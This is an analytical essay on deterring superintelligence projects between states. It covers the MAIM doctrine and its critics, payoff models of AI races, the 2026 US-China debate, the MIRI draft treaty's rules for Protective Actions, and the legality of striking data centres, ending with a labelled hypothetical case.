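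Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to wreck a project before it is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja call this pre-emption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a summary of the original paper, says states may "preventively sabotage" their rivals' projects, and "preventive" is the more accurate word. The Iranian comparison should also worry anyone who wants inspections, because inspectors lost access to most of Iran's nuclear sites after the bombing.

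The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates MAIM as a prediction from MAIM as advice. The prediction is that threats or acts of sabotage will keep the United States from building superintelligence alone. The advice is to encourage this situation, because the safest likely course is for the United States and China to improve their AI slowly together while each can still sabotage the other. The advice depends on the prediction. If governments will sabotage each other anyway, rules for doing so would probably make the world safer, but if they otherwise wouldn't, telling them to prepare for sabotage could start the conflict the rules were meant to contain.

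### Sabotage without a rule

Suppose an American company starts a training run of 10^26 FLOP in Texas, and Chinese hackers corrupt it. If both countries had agreed to a limit of 10^24 FLOP and the United States had barred inspectors, China could point to the broken agreement and offer to stop the attacks once inspectors were let back in. Without an agreement, the attacks would serve to protect China from an American lead. China might have a larger run of its own under way, and the United States could end the attacks only by accepting that it would not get ahead.

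MAIM therefore protects the balance of power but does not necessarily keep AI below a limit. Two countries that advanced at the same speed would give each other little reason for sabotage, even if both were approaching a system that neither could control. Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to respond to that danger, but a government that fears falling behind may tolerate a risk in its own laboratory even if it would bomb another country's laboratory over the same risk.

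Political scientists at RAND, an American research institute, have called threats to sabotage AI projects "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the coercion comes from a state that seeks total dominance, and that its rivals may treat the attempt as an act of war. Current law contradicts the second claim, because training a model is not an armed attack. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change once officials understand the stakes, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. Their moral argument is more convincing than their legal one, at least when the target is a government that has announced that it wants the model in order to dominate others. If the target is a company that wants to sell software, the saboteur would be guessing at what the company's government might do later.

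They also think deterrence could lead to an agreement. Governments seldom accept verification without a strong reason, and fear of sabotage could be one. States could begin by spying on each other and later replace some of the spying with inspections. But a government that expects sabotage also has a reason to keep inspectors out, because they would learn where its chips are and how it protects them.

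### Red lines and what rivals can see

AI models improve in small steps, so no single improvement is as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. If American models get slightly better each month, China has no obvious month in which to act. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem".

Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at an intelligence recursion, in which fully autonomous AI systems carry out AI research and design their successors. They also argue that a threat can work without an exact line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that threshold by taking down the American power grid.

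The power grid is weak evidence for this, because rivals have other reasons not to attack it and everyone would notice a national blackout. A recursion could also happen gradually, because a laboratory can hand over its research to AI one task at a time. A foreign intelligence agency would then have to judge whether the remaining human researchers still made a difference. A compute threshold is much easier to state and check, although it is a cruder measure of danger.

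David Abecassis, who worked on the MIRI draft, objects that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections range from months to years. If those projections prove too optimistic, they say, states could use the same transparency measures to enforce an earlier red line.

Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that rivals could see enough of each other's AI projects. A state might hide a data centre or spread a training run across several, and even if a project were in the open, rivals could not tell how dangerous its model was. Governments might also fail to understand the threat, since they now regard training a model as normal and firing missiles at data centres as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rival technology, and that Chinese analysts are probably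 as alert as American ones. They agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM.

That reply only partly succeeds. Poor visibility would be dangerous in any race, but more so if each side has prepared to attack on suspicion. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

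Wildeford and Delaney say that one way AI differs from nuclear weapons is that it is hard to know who carried out an AI attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a developer who expects sabotage may be deterred without knowing who would do it. But anonymity is a serious defect for enforcement, because a state can't comply with a demand if it doesn't know who is making it or what would end the attacks.

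### Whether sabotage would stop anything

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that MAIM attacks would reliably succeed, because a developer can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere. The RAND critics add that even a credible threat might not deter a state, because giving in would mean losing its AI project, which is roughly what it would lose in an attack.

A simple example shows the strength of this objection. Suppose a government values winning at $1 trillion, the attempt would cost $50 billion, and the government would lose only that money if sabotage succeeded. The attempt is worthwhile unless sabotage has more than a 95% chance of success. If the chance is lower, the saboteur could deter the government only by threatening further harm, such as sanctions or war.

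Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. A rival that expects sabotage has to spend money and effort on protection, which slows its research. It might also choose less risky methods if the threats apply mainly to an intelligence recursion. If it ignores every warning and refuses all transparency, other states will know more about its intentions and could justify stronger measures.

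The argument about delay is sound if someone uses the delay. The argument about intentions is weaker, because a government may protect its data centres only because it has heard that rivals plan to sabotage them. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy of this kind, in which the United States would threaten massive retaliation for any attack, harden its data centres and make its progress hard to judge. They call the strategy risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. It would leave the United States a chance of winning outright and make inspection nearly impossible.

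### Escalation

According to Wildeford and Delaney, the United States declared in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might therefore prefer risking American dominance to risking nuclear war. If American leaders expected this, they would not believe a Chinese threat to attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that the race itself creates the danger. They want states to discuss an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe responses, so that a small disruption can serve as a warning. This would help if both sides understood the ladder the same way. But if Chinese hackers slowed an American training run as a mild warning, American officials might mistake it for the start of a larger attack, particularly if the hackers had also entered systems the armed forces use.

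The attacker may make the opposite mistake and expect a small attack to stay small. Katzke and Futerman (2024) warn in *The Manhattan Trap* that a state facing an American superintelligence project might think it could destroy the American lead with a limited attack and avoid a full nuclear war. That would depend on the United States showing restraint after losing its most valuable project.

### Two kinds of game

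Katzke and Futerman describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather both hold back than win, and races only if it expects the other to race. They reject the assumption that each state would race if it could get away with it.

The table shows their payoffs beside those of a race that each side wants to win. Higher numbers are better, and the first number in each pair is state A's. The numbers for the race are invented, and differ from theirs only in that a state that races alone gets 12 instead of 2.

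| State A | State B | Trust problem | Race each wants to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| Holds back | Races | 0, 2 | 0, 12 |
| Races | Holds back | 2, 0 | 12, 0 |
| Races | Races | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In the trust problem, A does best by copying B. If B holds back, A gets 10 by holding back and 2 by racing. If B races, A gets nothing by holding back and 1 by racing. So A has to estimate the probability *p* that B is holding back, and should hold back itself if

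10*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*),

which is true when *p* is above one in nine, or about 11%. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 to each state, *p* would have to be above 50%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could be far from perfect and still work. Inspectors only need to make each side confident enough, and no one has to punish A for secret racing, because A would be worse off even if nobody caught it.

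In the other game, A gets more by racing whatever B does. A would therefore still race if inspectors proved that B was holding back, so an agreement needs a penalty as well. By the earlier formula for cheating, a state that gains 2 by racing and would lose 8 if caught will race unless the chance of getting caught is above 20%. If it would lose only 2, the chance has to be above 50%.

B could punish cheating by starting to race too, instead of with an air strike. A's payoff would then fall from 10 to 1, which is enough to deter A if its chance of getting caught is above about 18%. But B has to discover the cheating while it can still catch up. If the first state to finish wins permanently, a threat to start racing once it is too late to catch up won't deter A, and B would have to threaten something that stops A's run.

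### Which game the two governments are playing

Katzke and Futerman argue that racing to build superintelligence for security makes sense only if it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. That same advantage would give rivals reason to attack before the system is finished. A system that can defeat any army would also be a deadly threat to its makers if they lost control of it, and if they kept control, the few people in charge would have the means to overthrow their own government. A state would have to escape all three dangers to benefit from racing, so a well-informed government should prefer that nobody race.

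In one example, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore goes ahead. If verification reduced the 20% to 5%, the United States would reverse its decision without any threats.

This works because the United States in the example gets nothing from winning except safety. Suppose it also wants the power superintelligence would bring. Even if inspectors could guarantee that China had stopped, a 90% chance of winning would outweigh a 10% chance of catastrophe if the United States valued victory more than a ninth as much as avoiding the catastrophe. Katzke and Futerman exclude this by assuming that states seek survival rather than supremacy. But they also quote Dario Amodei, chief executive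 of the American AI company Anthropic, who wants democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority".

Both governments also have to see the danger. If China thinks it faces the trust problem while the United States thinks it is in a race it can win, the United States will race, and China's best response is to race too. In September 2025 the American delegate to the Security Council dismissed talk of existential risk, which suggests that persuading Washington may matter more than designing penalties for it.

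The other evidence comes from models and exercises. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* finds that the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes a modelled race less stable, which counts against MAIM. Adding shared catastrophic risks to the model could make cooperation worthwhile, much as Katzke and Futerman argue. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on an exercise about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks. Participants who thought AGI would favour whoever moved first wanted a more aggressive response, but carrying it out would mean bypassing the US government's normal procedures. Real leaders who see a first-mover advantage might also decide to hurry without thinking through the dangers.

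Verification carries a security risk even between states that want to cooperate. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because it is hard to show a rival enough to prove compliance without showing so much that you weaken your own security. This is easiest when the weapon is easy to tell apart from civilian technology and the economy does not depend on it. General AI meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would come closer, since it would need the very largest data centres, and they suggest keeping those apart from the chips that run military AI.

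They concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to use much less computation. Their optimism therefore applies more to a ban on giant projects than to the limit in the MIRI draft, which a warehouse with 1,000 chips could reach in a month.

They may also still rely on enforcement more than they suggest. They expect leaders who understand the danger to hold back partly because "the specter of such conflict may be enforcement enough". A government that holds back because it fears cheating would lead to conflict is responding to a threat, even if nobody has stated one.

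### Stokes's study and the reactions to it

The case for planning an attack on Chinese AI became a public argument in the late summer of 2026. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* on 27 August. Its author, Jacob Stokes, works at CNAS and is a former Obama administration official.

None of Stokes's nine recommendations proposes bombing China. The closest is an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene to prevent Chinese AGI. Another is to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first. Stokes also recommends talks with China about AI, better tracking of progress towards AGI, and programmes to cushion its effects on society.

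Press coverage made the study sound more warlike. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, presents it as a call for drills that go as far as military strikes on Chinese data centres. He quotes a passage in which a country that has fallen behind could "try to sabotage the leading state's AGI systems" by infiltration or cyberattack, but the passage describes this option without recommending it.

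Stokes was more explicit at an online event in early September. According to *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026), on the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞, he said that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need before taking extreme measures. He discussed measures ranging from diplomacy to physical attacks on data centres, and acknowledged that such options could lead to all-out war. So the press had not invented the subject of force. An exercise about how to intervene would be incomplete without it, though the exercise may also show officials why they should not use force.

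The study itself gives some reasons for caution. Stokes argues that building AGI would not automatically let either country dominate the world, because that country would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power, and might fail. He also doubts that China's AI community is guided by AGI as Silicon Valley is. If he is right, the United States would have time to respond after a Chinese breakthrough, and much less reason to attack before one. He adds that the arrival of AGI might be neither sudden nor observable, so an American president could be asked to approve a strike without knowing whether the time for it had come.

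William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called the idea of such strikes extremely reckless. He objected that the United States would risk war with another nuclear power over what a data centre might do. Any preventive strike responds to a threat that may never materialise, but a country that mistakenly attacks a nuclear-armed rival could be destroyed in retaliation.

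Hu Xijin, the former editor of the Chinese state-run newspaper *Global Times*, wrote on 5 September that Beijing should treat an attack on its data centres as a declaration of war. He wanted China to respond by striking American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific, as well as targets in the United States, and to keep strengthening its nuclear arsenal. Hu is a commentator and was not announcing government policy. He said he did not want a war and hoped the threat would prevent one.

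Hu's article illustrates why an American threat to bomb might not be believed. He would answer the first bomb on a data centre with attacks on American soil, so an agreed escalation ladder also looks a long way off. Cyber sabotage might provoke less, and Wilkins quotes Stokes's view that it "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". But nobody can safely test either that view or Hu's threat.

### What the talks have produced

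The US and Chinese governments were preparing to negotiate while commentators argued about bombing. CNAS notes that Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. In early September, 蕃新聞 cited a Reuters report that the first formal talks on AI safety would take place in mid-September, with AI-driven cyberattacks on the agenda, before a meeting between the presidents planned for the 24th.

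By December the United States and China had agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and in Shenzhen their presidents had endorsed human control over major military decisions. Xi and President Biden had reached a narrower agreement in November 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A promise about military decisions does not restrict AI training, and neither country has accepted the other's inspectors.

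Dialogue could still be useful, because the trust problem is partly about what each side believes. American and Chinese scientists could compare evidence on whether models escape control, and officials could explain which activities would alarm them most. The governments could also agree to announce very large training runs in advance. None of this would require a penalty, and a country that later broke the announcement agreement would give the other an early warning.

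### Rules enforced only against the weak

If other states can't coerce the United States or China, an AI agreement might be strictly enforced against Brazil while China is only asked to comply. Brazil would have reason to object, but another country's escape from enforcement wouldn't excuse Brazil's own violations. If Brazil were training a system that might kill millions, an American company doing the same would not make Brazil's system safe.

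The reason for the unequal treatment also matters. Police may arrest a burglar even if they can't arrest a heavily armed gang without a massacre. Similarly, NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999, but it did not bomb Russia over its war in Chechnya later that year. The risk of nuclear war was a good reason not to attack Russia, and it did not by itself make the Kosovo campaign wrong.

A government that exceeds the limit at home while punishing others for exceeding it can't credibly claim to be protecting everyone, and the states it punishes will suspect it of protecting its own lead. Such enforcement would also achieve little. If American and Chinese projects accounted for 90% of the total risk, perfect enforcement against every other country would remove at most the remaining 10%.

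Governments also learn from selective enforcement that nuclear weapons protect them. Foreign powers have bombed Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran, but nobody has bombed North Korea since it first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. If states enforced an AI agreement only against countries without nuclear weapons, a country that wanted to keep its data centres might decide that it needed a bomb.

Some proposals are openly unequal. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes a proposal for an "AI cartel", on the grounds that traditional arms control suits AGI poorly. A cartel's members restrain themselves because each gains from doing so, so a cartel may need less enforcement than a treaty imposed on unwilling states. But countries outside it would have little reason to think it had the authority to inspect them.

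An agreement between states of unequal power could still have reasonably fair rules. The strongest states would obey the same limit as everyone else, admit the same inspectors and face the same automatic loss of chip supplies if they refused. Negotiators could also rule out, for every state, any measure they would never use against the United States or China. This seems right for ordinary violations, because a breach that doesn't justify bombing the United States doesn't justify bombing Brazil either. It is harder to accept when a small country is close to completing something catastrophic, because the people in danger could fairly object to dying for the sake of equal treatment.

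### Who could enforce a rule against the United States or China

International courts can rule against a great power but can't make it obey. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had unlawfully used force against Nicaragua, and the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. In 2016 an arbitral tribunal rejected most of China's claims in the South China Sea, and China declared the ruling null and void. Such rulings can still embarrass a government and encourage others to oppose it, but they work too slowly to stop a training run.

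Suppliers have more direct leverage. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could together slow an American project considerably. But they rely on American protection, so they would probably do so only if the agreement required it automatically and the United States had accepted that in advance. They have less to threaten China with, because it has already lost access to many of the best products, but they could offer to restore some of that access in return for inspections.

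Domestic law may be the most promising way to enforce a limit inside the United States. After the country joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed a law in 1998 that made violations a federal crime, so American prosecutors can act against an American company without foreign pressure. A similar AI law could also protect engineers who report a secret training run. But the 1998 law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention contains no such exception. An AI law with the same clause would be of little use if the government were responsible for the forbidden project. In China, where the Communist Party controls the courts, domestic enforcement would depend on whether the leadership wanted to keep the limit.

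That leaves each country watching the other. The most useful and least dangerous penalty would be for the innocent side to resume its own work, as in the payoff example. This gives both countries a reason to keep some capacity in reserve, which they could also use to cheat.

### Restraint without an agreement

A government can also try to build trust by acting first. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as others did not. The Soviet Union responded well, and that August it signed a treaty with the United States and Britain banning such tests. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush withdrew most of America's short-range nuclear weapons from abroad, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps about a week later.

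Other attempts to win a rival's restraint by stopping first failed. Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, but the United States went on testing, and he resumed in February 1987. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union joined a treaty banning them and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Kennedy's promise to stop atmospheric tests was easier to rely on because such tests are easy to detect. He also gave up little, because he could still test underground and could resume atmospheric tests if the Soviets did.

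A unilateral pause in AI training would be safest if it had the same features. The United States could switch off one very large training site for a fixed period, let Chinese or neutral engineers confirm that it was idle, and offer to extend the pause if China did the same. Satellites could check part of this. The United States would lose some weeks of work, and China would learn something about American intentions even if it declined. If the United States paused everything for years with no way to check China, it would repeat Nixon's gamble with more at stake.

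Some steps would not slow research. A government could publish the size of its largest clusters, move military AI to separate buildings so that inspectors could later visit the others, or announce that it would not start a recursion while talks continued. Hendrycks and Khoja also advise against hardening AI projects in ways that a rival might see as a drastic escalation.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, see an all-out race as a serious danger to the United States and want to make the AI ecosystem more resilient instead. They draw on the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War. Submarines that could survive a first strike, for example, gave both sides less reason to fire early. Similarly, a country confident that it could withstand a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to panic and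 attack.

Resilience conflicts with MAIM, which works only if rivals can still disrupt one another's projects. A government could partly reconcile the two by choosing what to protect. Protecting its nuclear forces, power grids and hospitals would reduce its fear of a rival's AI without threatening anyone. Burying a training cluster under a mountain would alarm the rival and prevent useful satellite inspection, so a government that wanted to show restraint would leave its largest clusters above ground.

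## Who decides, what may be attacked and when it must stop

Governments willing to use force against a forbidden AI project would still have to settle who orders an attack, what it may hit and what ends it. Article XII of the MIRI draft is the fullest attempt at such rules. It lets the attacking state decide first, and everyone else judges the attack afterwards.

### From evidence to attack

Under Article XII, any party may act alone once it has "credible evidence" of activities aimed at superintelligence that break the agreement's limits. The draft doesn't define "credible evidence" or require anyone else to check the evidence before an attack. A government could therefore bomb a site on much weaker evidence than an air strike ought to require.

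The attacker also doesn't have to prove what the developer intended, because under Article II, the parties must assume that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence. But this ties the use of force to limits that MIRI deliberately set low. The post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to any further training of a model built before the agreement. A company with 100 H100s could exceed that limit in 29 days while training an old model to read X-rays. Unless it had an exemption, other states would have to presume that it was trying to create superintelligence.

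The head of the agreement's technical body can lower a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous, and the change lasts 30 days unless the council extends it. A lawful training run could therefore become unlawful overnight, and Article XII doesn't specify how long the developer has to stop before others may act.

Force is supposed to be a last resort, used after trade or asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, but Article XII makes an exception for "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". Nearly every training run is time-sensitive, so the exception could cover most cases. Even where it doesn't apply, the attacker only has to try a milder measure first, without waiting to see whether it works. MIRI's summary is stricter, allowing force only in emergencies or after states have exhausted the alternatives. The treaty itself should use the summary's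 wording.

The permitted actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips, and disabling or destroying hardware and the facilities that support it. These are only examples, so negotiators who wanted to protect the engineers from attack would have to add a ban. They would also have to decide who keeps any seized chips, because ten thousand H100s cost about $300 million at 2025 prices, enough to tempt a government to exaggerate a threat.

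Scher and colleagues cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and of Iran in June 2025 as precedents for Protective Actions. Inspectors lost most of their access after both bombings.

### Limits on the attack and how it ends

Attackers must minimise harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". This rule is weaker than the law of war, which forbids some attacks no matter how useful they would be.

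Article XII also bans using a Protective Action as a pretext for taking territory, overthrowing a government, extracting resources or pursuing wider military aims. It rules out permanent but not temporary occupation. Turkey's long military presence in Cyprus suggests that a fixed withdrawal date would be harder to evade than a ban on permanent occupation.

The attacker has to publish a statement at the start of the action, or "as soon as security permits". The statement must explain the protective purpose, identify the activities and assets under attack, set out the conditions for stopping and promise to stop once they are met. The attacker doesn't have to publish its evidence, so other governments might not be able to tell from the statement whether the accusation was true. A state that secretly sabotaged a project could also delay its statement for years on security grounds.

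The action must end when any one of three things happens:

- The coalition certifies that the forbidden activities have stopped.
- Someone verifies that the target has surrendered or destroyed its chip clusters or other assets that could produce superintelligence.
- The attacker decides that the threat has abated.

Each member of the Executive Council can veto the technical body's decisions, so an American or Chinese attacker could block a certificate that would end its own campaign. The second condition doesn't specify who verifies. It also fits AI badly, because someone may have copied the model's weights before the chips were destroyed. The target could argue that the action must end because the chips are gone, but the attacker could insist on continuing until it finds the weights, and a search for a portable drive could go on indefinitely.

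### Retaliation and review

The parties promise not to treat "measured" Protective Actions as provocations or answer them with reprisals or sanctions, and this promise would bind the country under attack. Its government would probably reply that the attack wasn't measured, and the draft provides no quick way to settle that dispute. If the government lodged a complaint, the attacker would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself.

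The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards. In the paper, the United States and China would have to agree on the result. If the United States bombed a data centre in Brazil, it could block a finding against itself. If it bombed one in China, the two members would almost certainly disagree and the review would reach no result. Only an attacker without a seat on the council could be sure that the review would reach a judgement.

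*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has almost the same Article XII but a very different council.

| | Version published with the book | Version in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Council | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China at first |
| Votes needed to order a challenge inspection | A majority | Both members |
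| Votes needed to find an attack improper | A majority | Both members |
| Attacker's vote in its own case | Counts, but can't block a finding alone | Can block a finding alone |
| Duty to report the review | To a conference of all parties | None |

In the book's version, eight of the fifteen members could condemn an American attack even if the United States voted no. The paper's smaller council is easier for Washington and Beijing to accept, and Scher and colleagues argue that fewer members can change the rules faster. But a review of a past attack doesn't need to be fast, so negotiators could let the two large powers set the thresholds and give the reviews to a wider body in which the attacker had no vote.

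Neither version provides compensation. A council that found an attack improper could impose extra monitoring, take away the attacker's AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions against it. These penalties suit a state that has trained a forbidden model, but they do little for the family of a technician killed in a mistaken air strike.

### Countries outside the agreement

Article XII cannot bind a state that hasn't joined the treaty. That state, and any of its allies that also haven't joined, keep whatever rights they have to defend themselves, impose sanctions or go to the Security Council.

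The limits on attackers would still apply when the target is a state outside the agreement, but the attacker would owe compliance to the other parties rather than to the target. Only parties could start the complaint procedure, though the drafters could easily open it to outsiders.

Article I also requires parties to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against projects in non-party states. A neighbouring party that closed its airspace to the bombers would have to argue that the attack was unreasonable.

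In their notes on chip production, Scher and colleagues count members' freedom to make and own chips "without a protective response from other states" as an incentive to join. A non-member could fairly read that as a threat. If a government joined out of fear, its consent might not be valid.

### Other ways to decide

For nuclear materials, the IAEA accuses a state of a breach and the Security Council decides how to respond. This gives reasonable protection against false alarms, because the agency's own staff examine the evidence. It also makes it harder to invent a pretext, because the government that wants to attack can't write the report. But the first sanctions on Iran came fifteen months after the IAEA's board found it in breach in September 2005, and any permanent member of the Council could have vetoed them.

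An AI agency might also be less independent than the IAEA. The technical body in the MIRI draft would rely mainly on the parties for intelligence about hidden projects, so it could repeat an accuser's mistake. It would need its own analysts and inspectors to be much of a safeguard.

No state has a veto under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose council decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority. In April 2020 OPCW investigators concluded that Syria's air force had carried out three chemical attacks in March 2017. A year later the convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15. The investigators had time to check the facts, and nobody could use the procedure as a pretext for war, because it doesn't authorise force. But it was far too slow to deal with an AI training run. The most serious cases also go to the Security Council, where any permanent member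 can veto action.

In 2004, the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed permitting preventive force but holding states accountable for it. A government that wanted to attack would first present its evidence to the Security Council. If the Council approved, an impartial body would investigate after the attack, with free access to the country attacked. Attackers whose claims proved false would face penalties such as paying compensation. If the claims proved true, states that had opposed the attack might have to share the costs. If the Council failed to act, the attackers could seek approval from a coalition of democracies under similar rules.

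This deals with false alarms and pretexts better than the MIRI draft does, because a government that knows it may have to pay has a reason to check its evidence. The coalition of democracies is meant to overcome deadlock, but for AI it would exclude China, without which no agreement is likely to work. The investigation afterwards would be harder than in a nuclear case, because an air strike could destroy the site's logs and let a mistaken attacker escape blame. The scheme would therefore need to make an attacker pay if it can't prove its accusation afterwards.

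The philosopher Steven Lee objected that Buchanan and Keohane's scheme leaves out the most important step in justifying preventive force, which is to show how a state can be liable to be attacked when its aggression is only expected. Just as a fair trial can't make an innocent person guilty, a fair procedure for authorizing force can only help determine whether a state is liable.

Buchanan and Keohane think that wrongly exposing others to a grave risk can be enough. That reply is stronger when the target is a state that has broken an AI agreement than when it is a non-party whose scientists honestly believe their model is safe. Lee's objection would still apply to an attack on the non-party, however many governments approved it. Good procedures are still worth having, because they make it less likely that anyone bombs a country that was doing nothing dangerous.

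### Attacks on data centres in 2026

States began bombing data centres this year, in wars unrelated to AI inspection. On 1 March Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone damaged a third site, in Bahrain, apparently by hitting something nearby. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls this the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said the sites supported "the enemy's military and intelligence activities", according to Lawfare. The Intercept (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any armed force had used them.

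People across the Gulf lost access to banking, payment and food delivery services. In April a second group of Amazon facilities in Bahrain failed, taking the company's whole Bahrain region offline. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Amazon announced on 15 September that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three UAE zones. Most customers had already moved, many using backups.

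Russia began striking Ukrainian data centres in mid-September. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026) lists eight damaged in Kyiv. One attack cut off internet subscribers in Kyiv, Vinnytsia and Khmelnytskyi, and another disrupted television broadcasts. On 19 October, a missile destroyed a site belonging to the telecoms company Datagroup, which reported no staff injuries and kept serving customers from backup sites. Ukraine's foreign minister accused Russia of trying to block air-raid alerts.

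Ukraine retaliated in October against Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. The drone maker Fire Point said its aircraft had disabled several modules of Yandex's biggest data centre, a 63-megawatt site in the Kaluga region, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that the attacks put three Yandex sites out of action that week and severely disrupted email, payments and navigation across Russia. The sites also held Yandex's three supercomputers, whose American chips Russia will find hard to replace.

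The Yandex strikes are the closest example so far of what a Protective Action might do. They probably set back Russian AI, and they also stopped ordinary people from paying for things. The backups in Ukraine and the Gulf also point to a problem for attackers, since an AI developer can move its work just as a bank can.

### When a data centre is a lawful target

The law of war applies once one state attacks another, whether or not it had the right to attack, so a Protective Action would have to comply with that law from its first strike.

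According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a data centre is a civilian object and may not be targeted unless it meets two conditions. It must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances. A site that processes intelligence or runs targeting software for an army at war would normally meet both. A contract between the site's owner and an army isn't enough by itself, and neither is past training of a military model there.

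This creates a serious problem for Article XII that the MIRI draft doesn't address. If a private company is training a forbidden model to sell, its data centre contributes nothing to military action. Destroying the site might prevent a catastrophe, but a military advantage means hindering an enemy's operations or improving one's own. So the law of war would seem to protect the site even if the model were extremely dangerous. The attacker would have a better argument if an army was going to use the finished model, but would need to be nearly certain of that.

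When in doubt, attackers must treat a site as civilian. Iranian state television said the aim of the March attacks was to identify the data centres' role in supporting the enemy, but the law requires attackers to establish that role before they attack.

Many data centres serve both soldiers and civilians. Lawyers generally agree that military use can make the whole building a target, but they disagree about how to count the civilian part. If an army uses 100 of a building's 1,000 servers, the United States and Israel hold that the attacker can ignore damage to the other 900, while the International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must count it as civilian loss.

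On both views the attacker has to consider harm to staff, neighbours and anyone else who would foreseeably be killed or injured because the servers had failed. Planners who expect 20 patients to die because hospitals lose their records must count those deaths, but they don't have to count an afternoon without mobile banking unless it leads to something worse, such as hunger. Lawyers haven't settled whether lost data counts as damage in its own right.

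The attacker must then compare the expected civilian harm with the military advantage, and call off the attack if the harm would be excessive. There is no formula for this. A backup site elsewhere reduces the advantage of bombing this one, so fewer civilian deaths would be enough to make the attack unlawful. The attacker must also take feasible precautions, such as disabling the military servers with a cyber operation if that would work. The host country has a duty to keep military computing away from hospital systems where it can, but even if it fails to do so, the attacker must still include harm to patients in the comparison.

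Outsiders rarely know which services a building hosts. Just Security concludes that nobody can judge the March attacks definitively on public information, and Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) warns that such strikes risk being indiscriminate and unlawful. A government planning a Protective Action would have the same problem, and a state that has shut out inspectors is unlikely to disclose which hospitals rely on the building.

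The owners and customers of an attacked data centre probably wouldn't receive compensation. Tech Policy Press cites an old ruling that the United States owed a private telegraph company nothing for wartime damage to its cables, partly because the company had to carry Spanish government messages. A data centre with some government customers would be in a similar position.

### An invented case

Suppose the paper's version of the agreement is in force in 2030, and an invented country called Toria has joined it. A company there hides 5,000 H100s in a commercial data centre that also stores records for 40 hospitals. It starts a 58-day training run of 10^25 FLOP, ten times the limit.

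| Date | What happens | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The run begins. It passes 10^24 FLOP on 6 March. | The chips and their cooling draw about 7 megawatts, which is hard to notice in a larger site. |
| 12 March | An engineer tells American intelligence. | The engineer may be mistaken or lying. |
| 19 March | Analysts think a forbidden run is 70% likely. | The United States could call the case time-sensitive and attack at once. |
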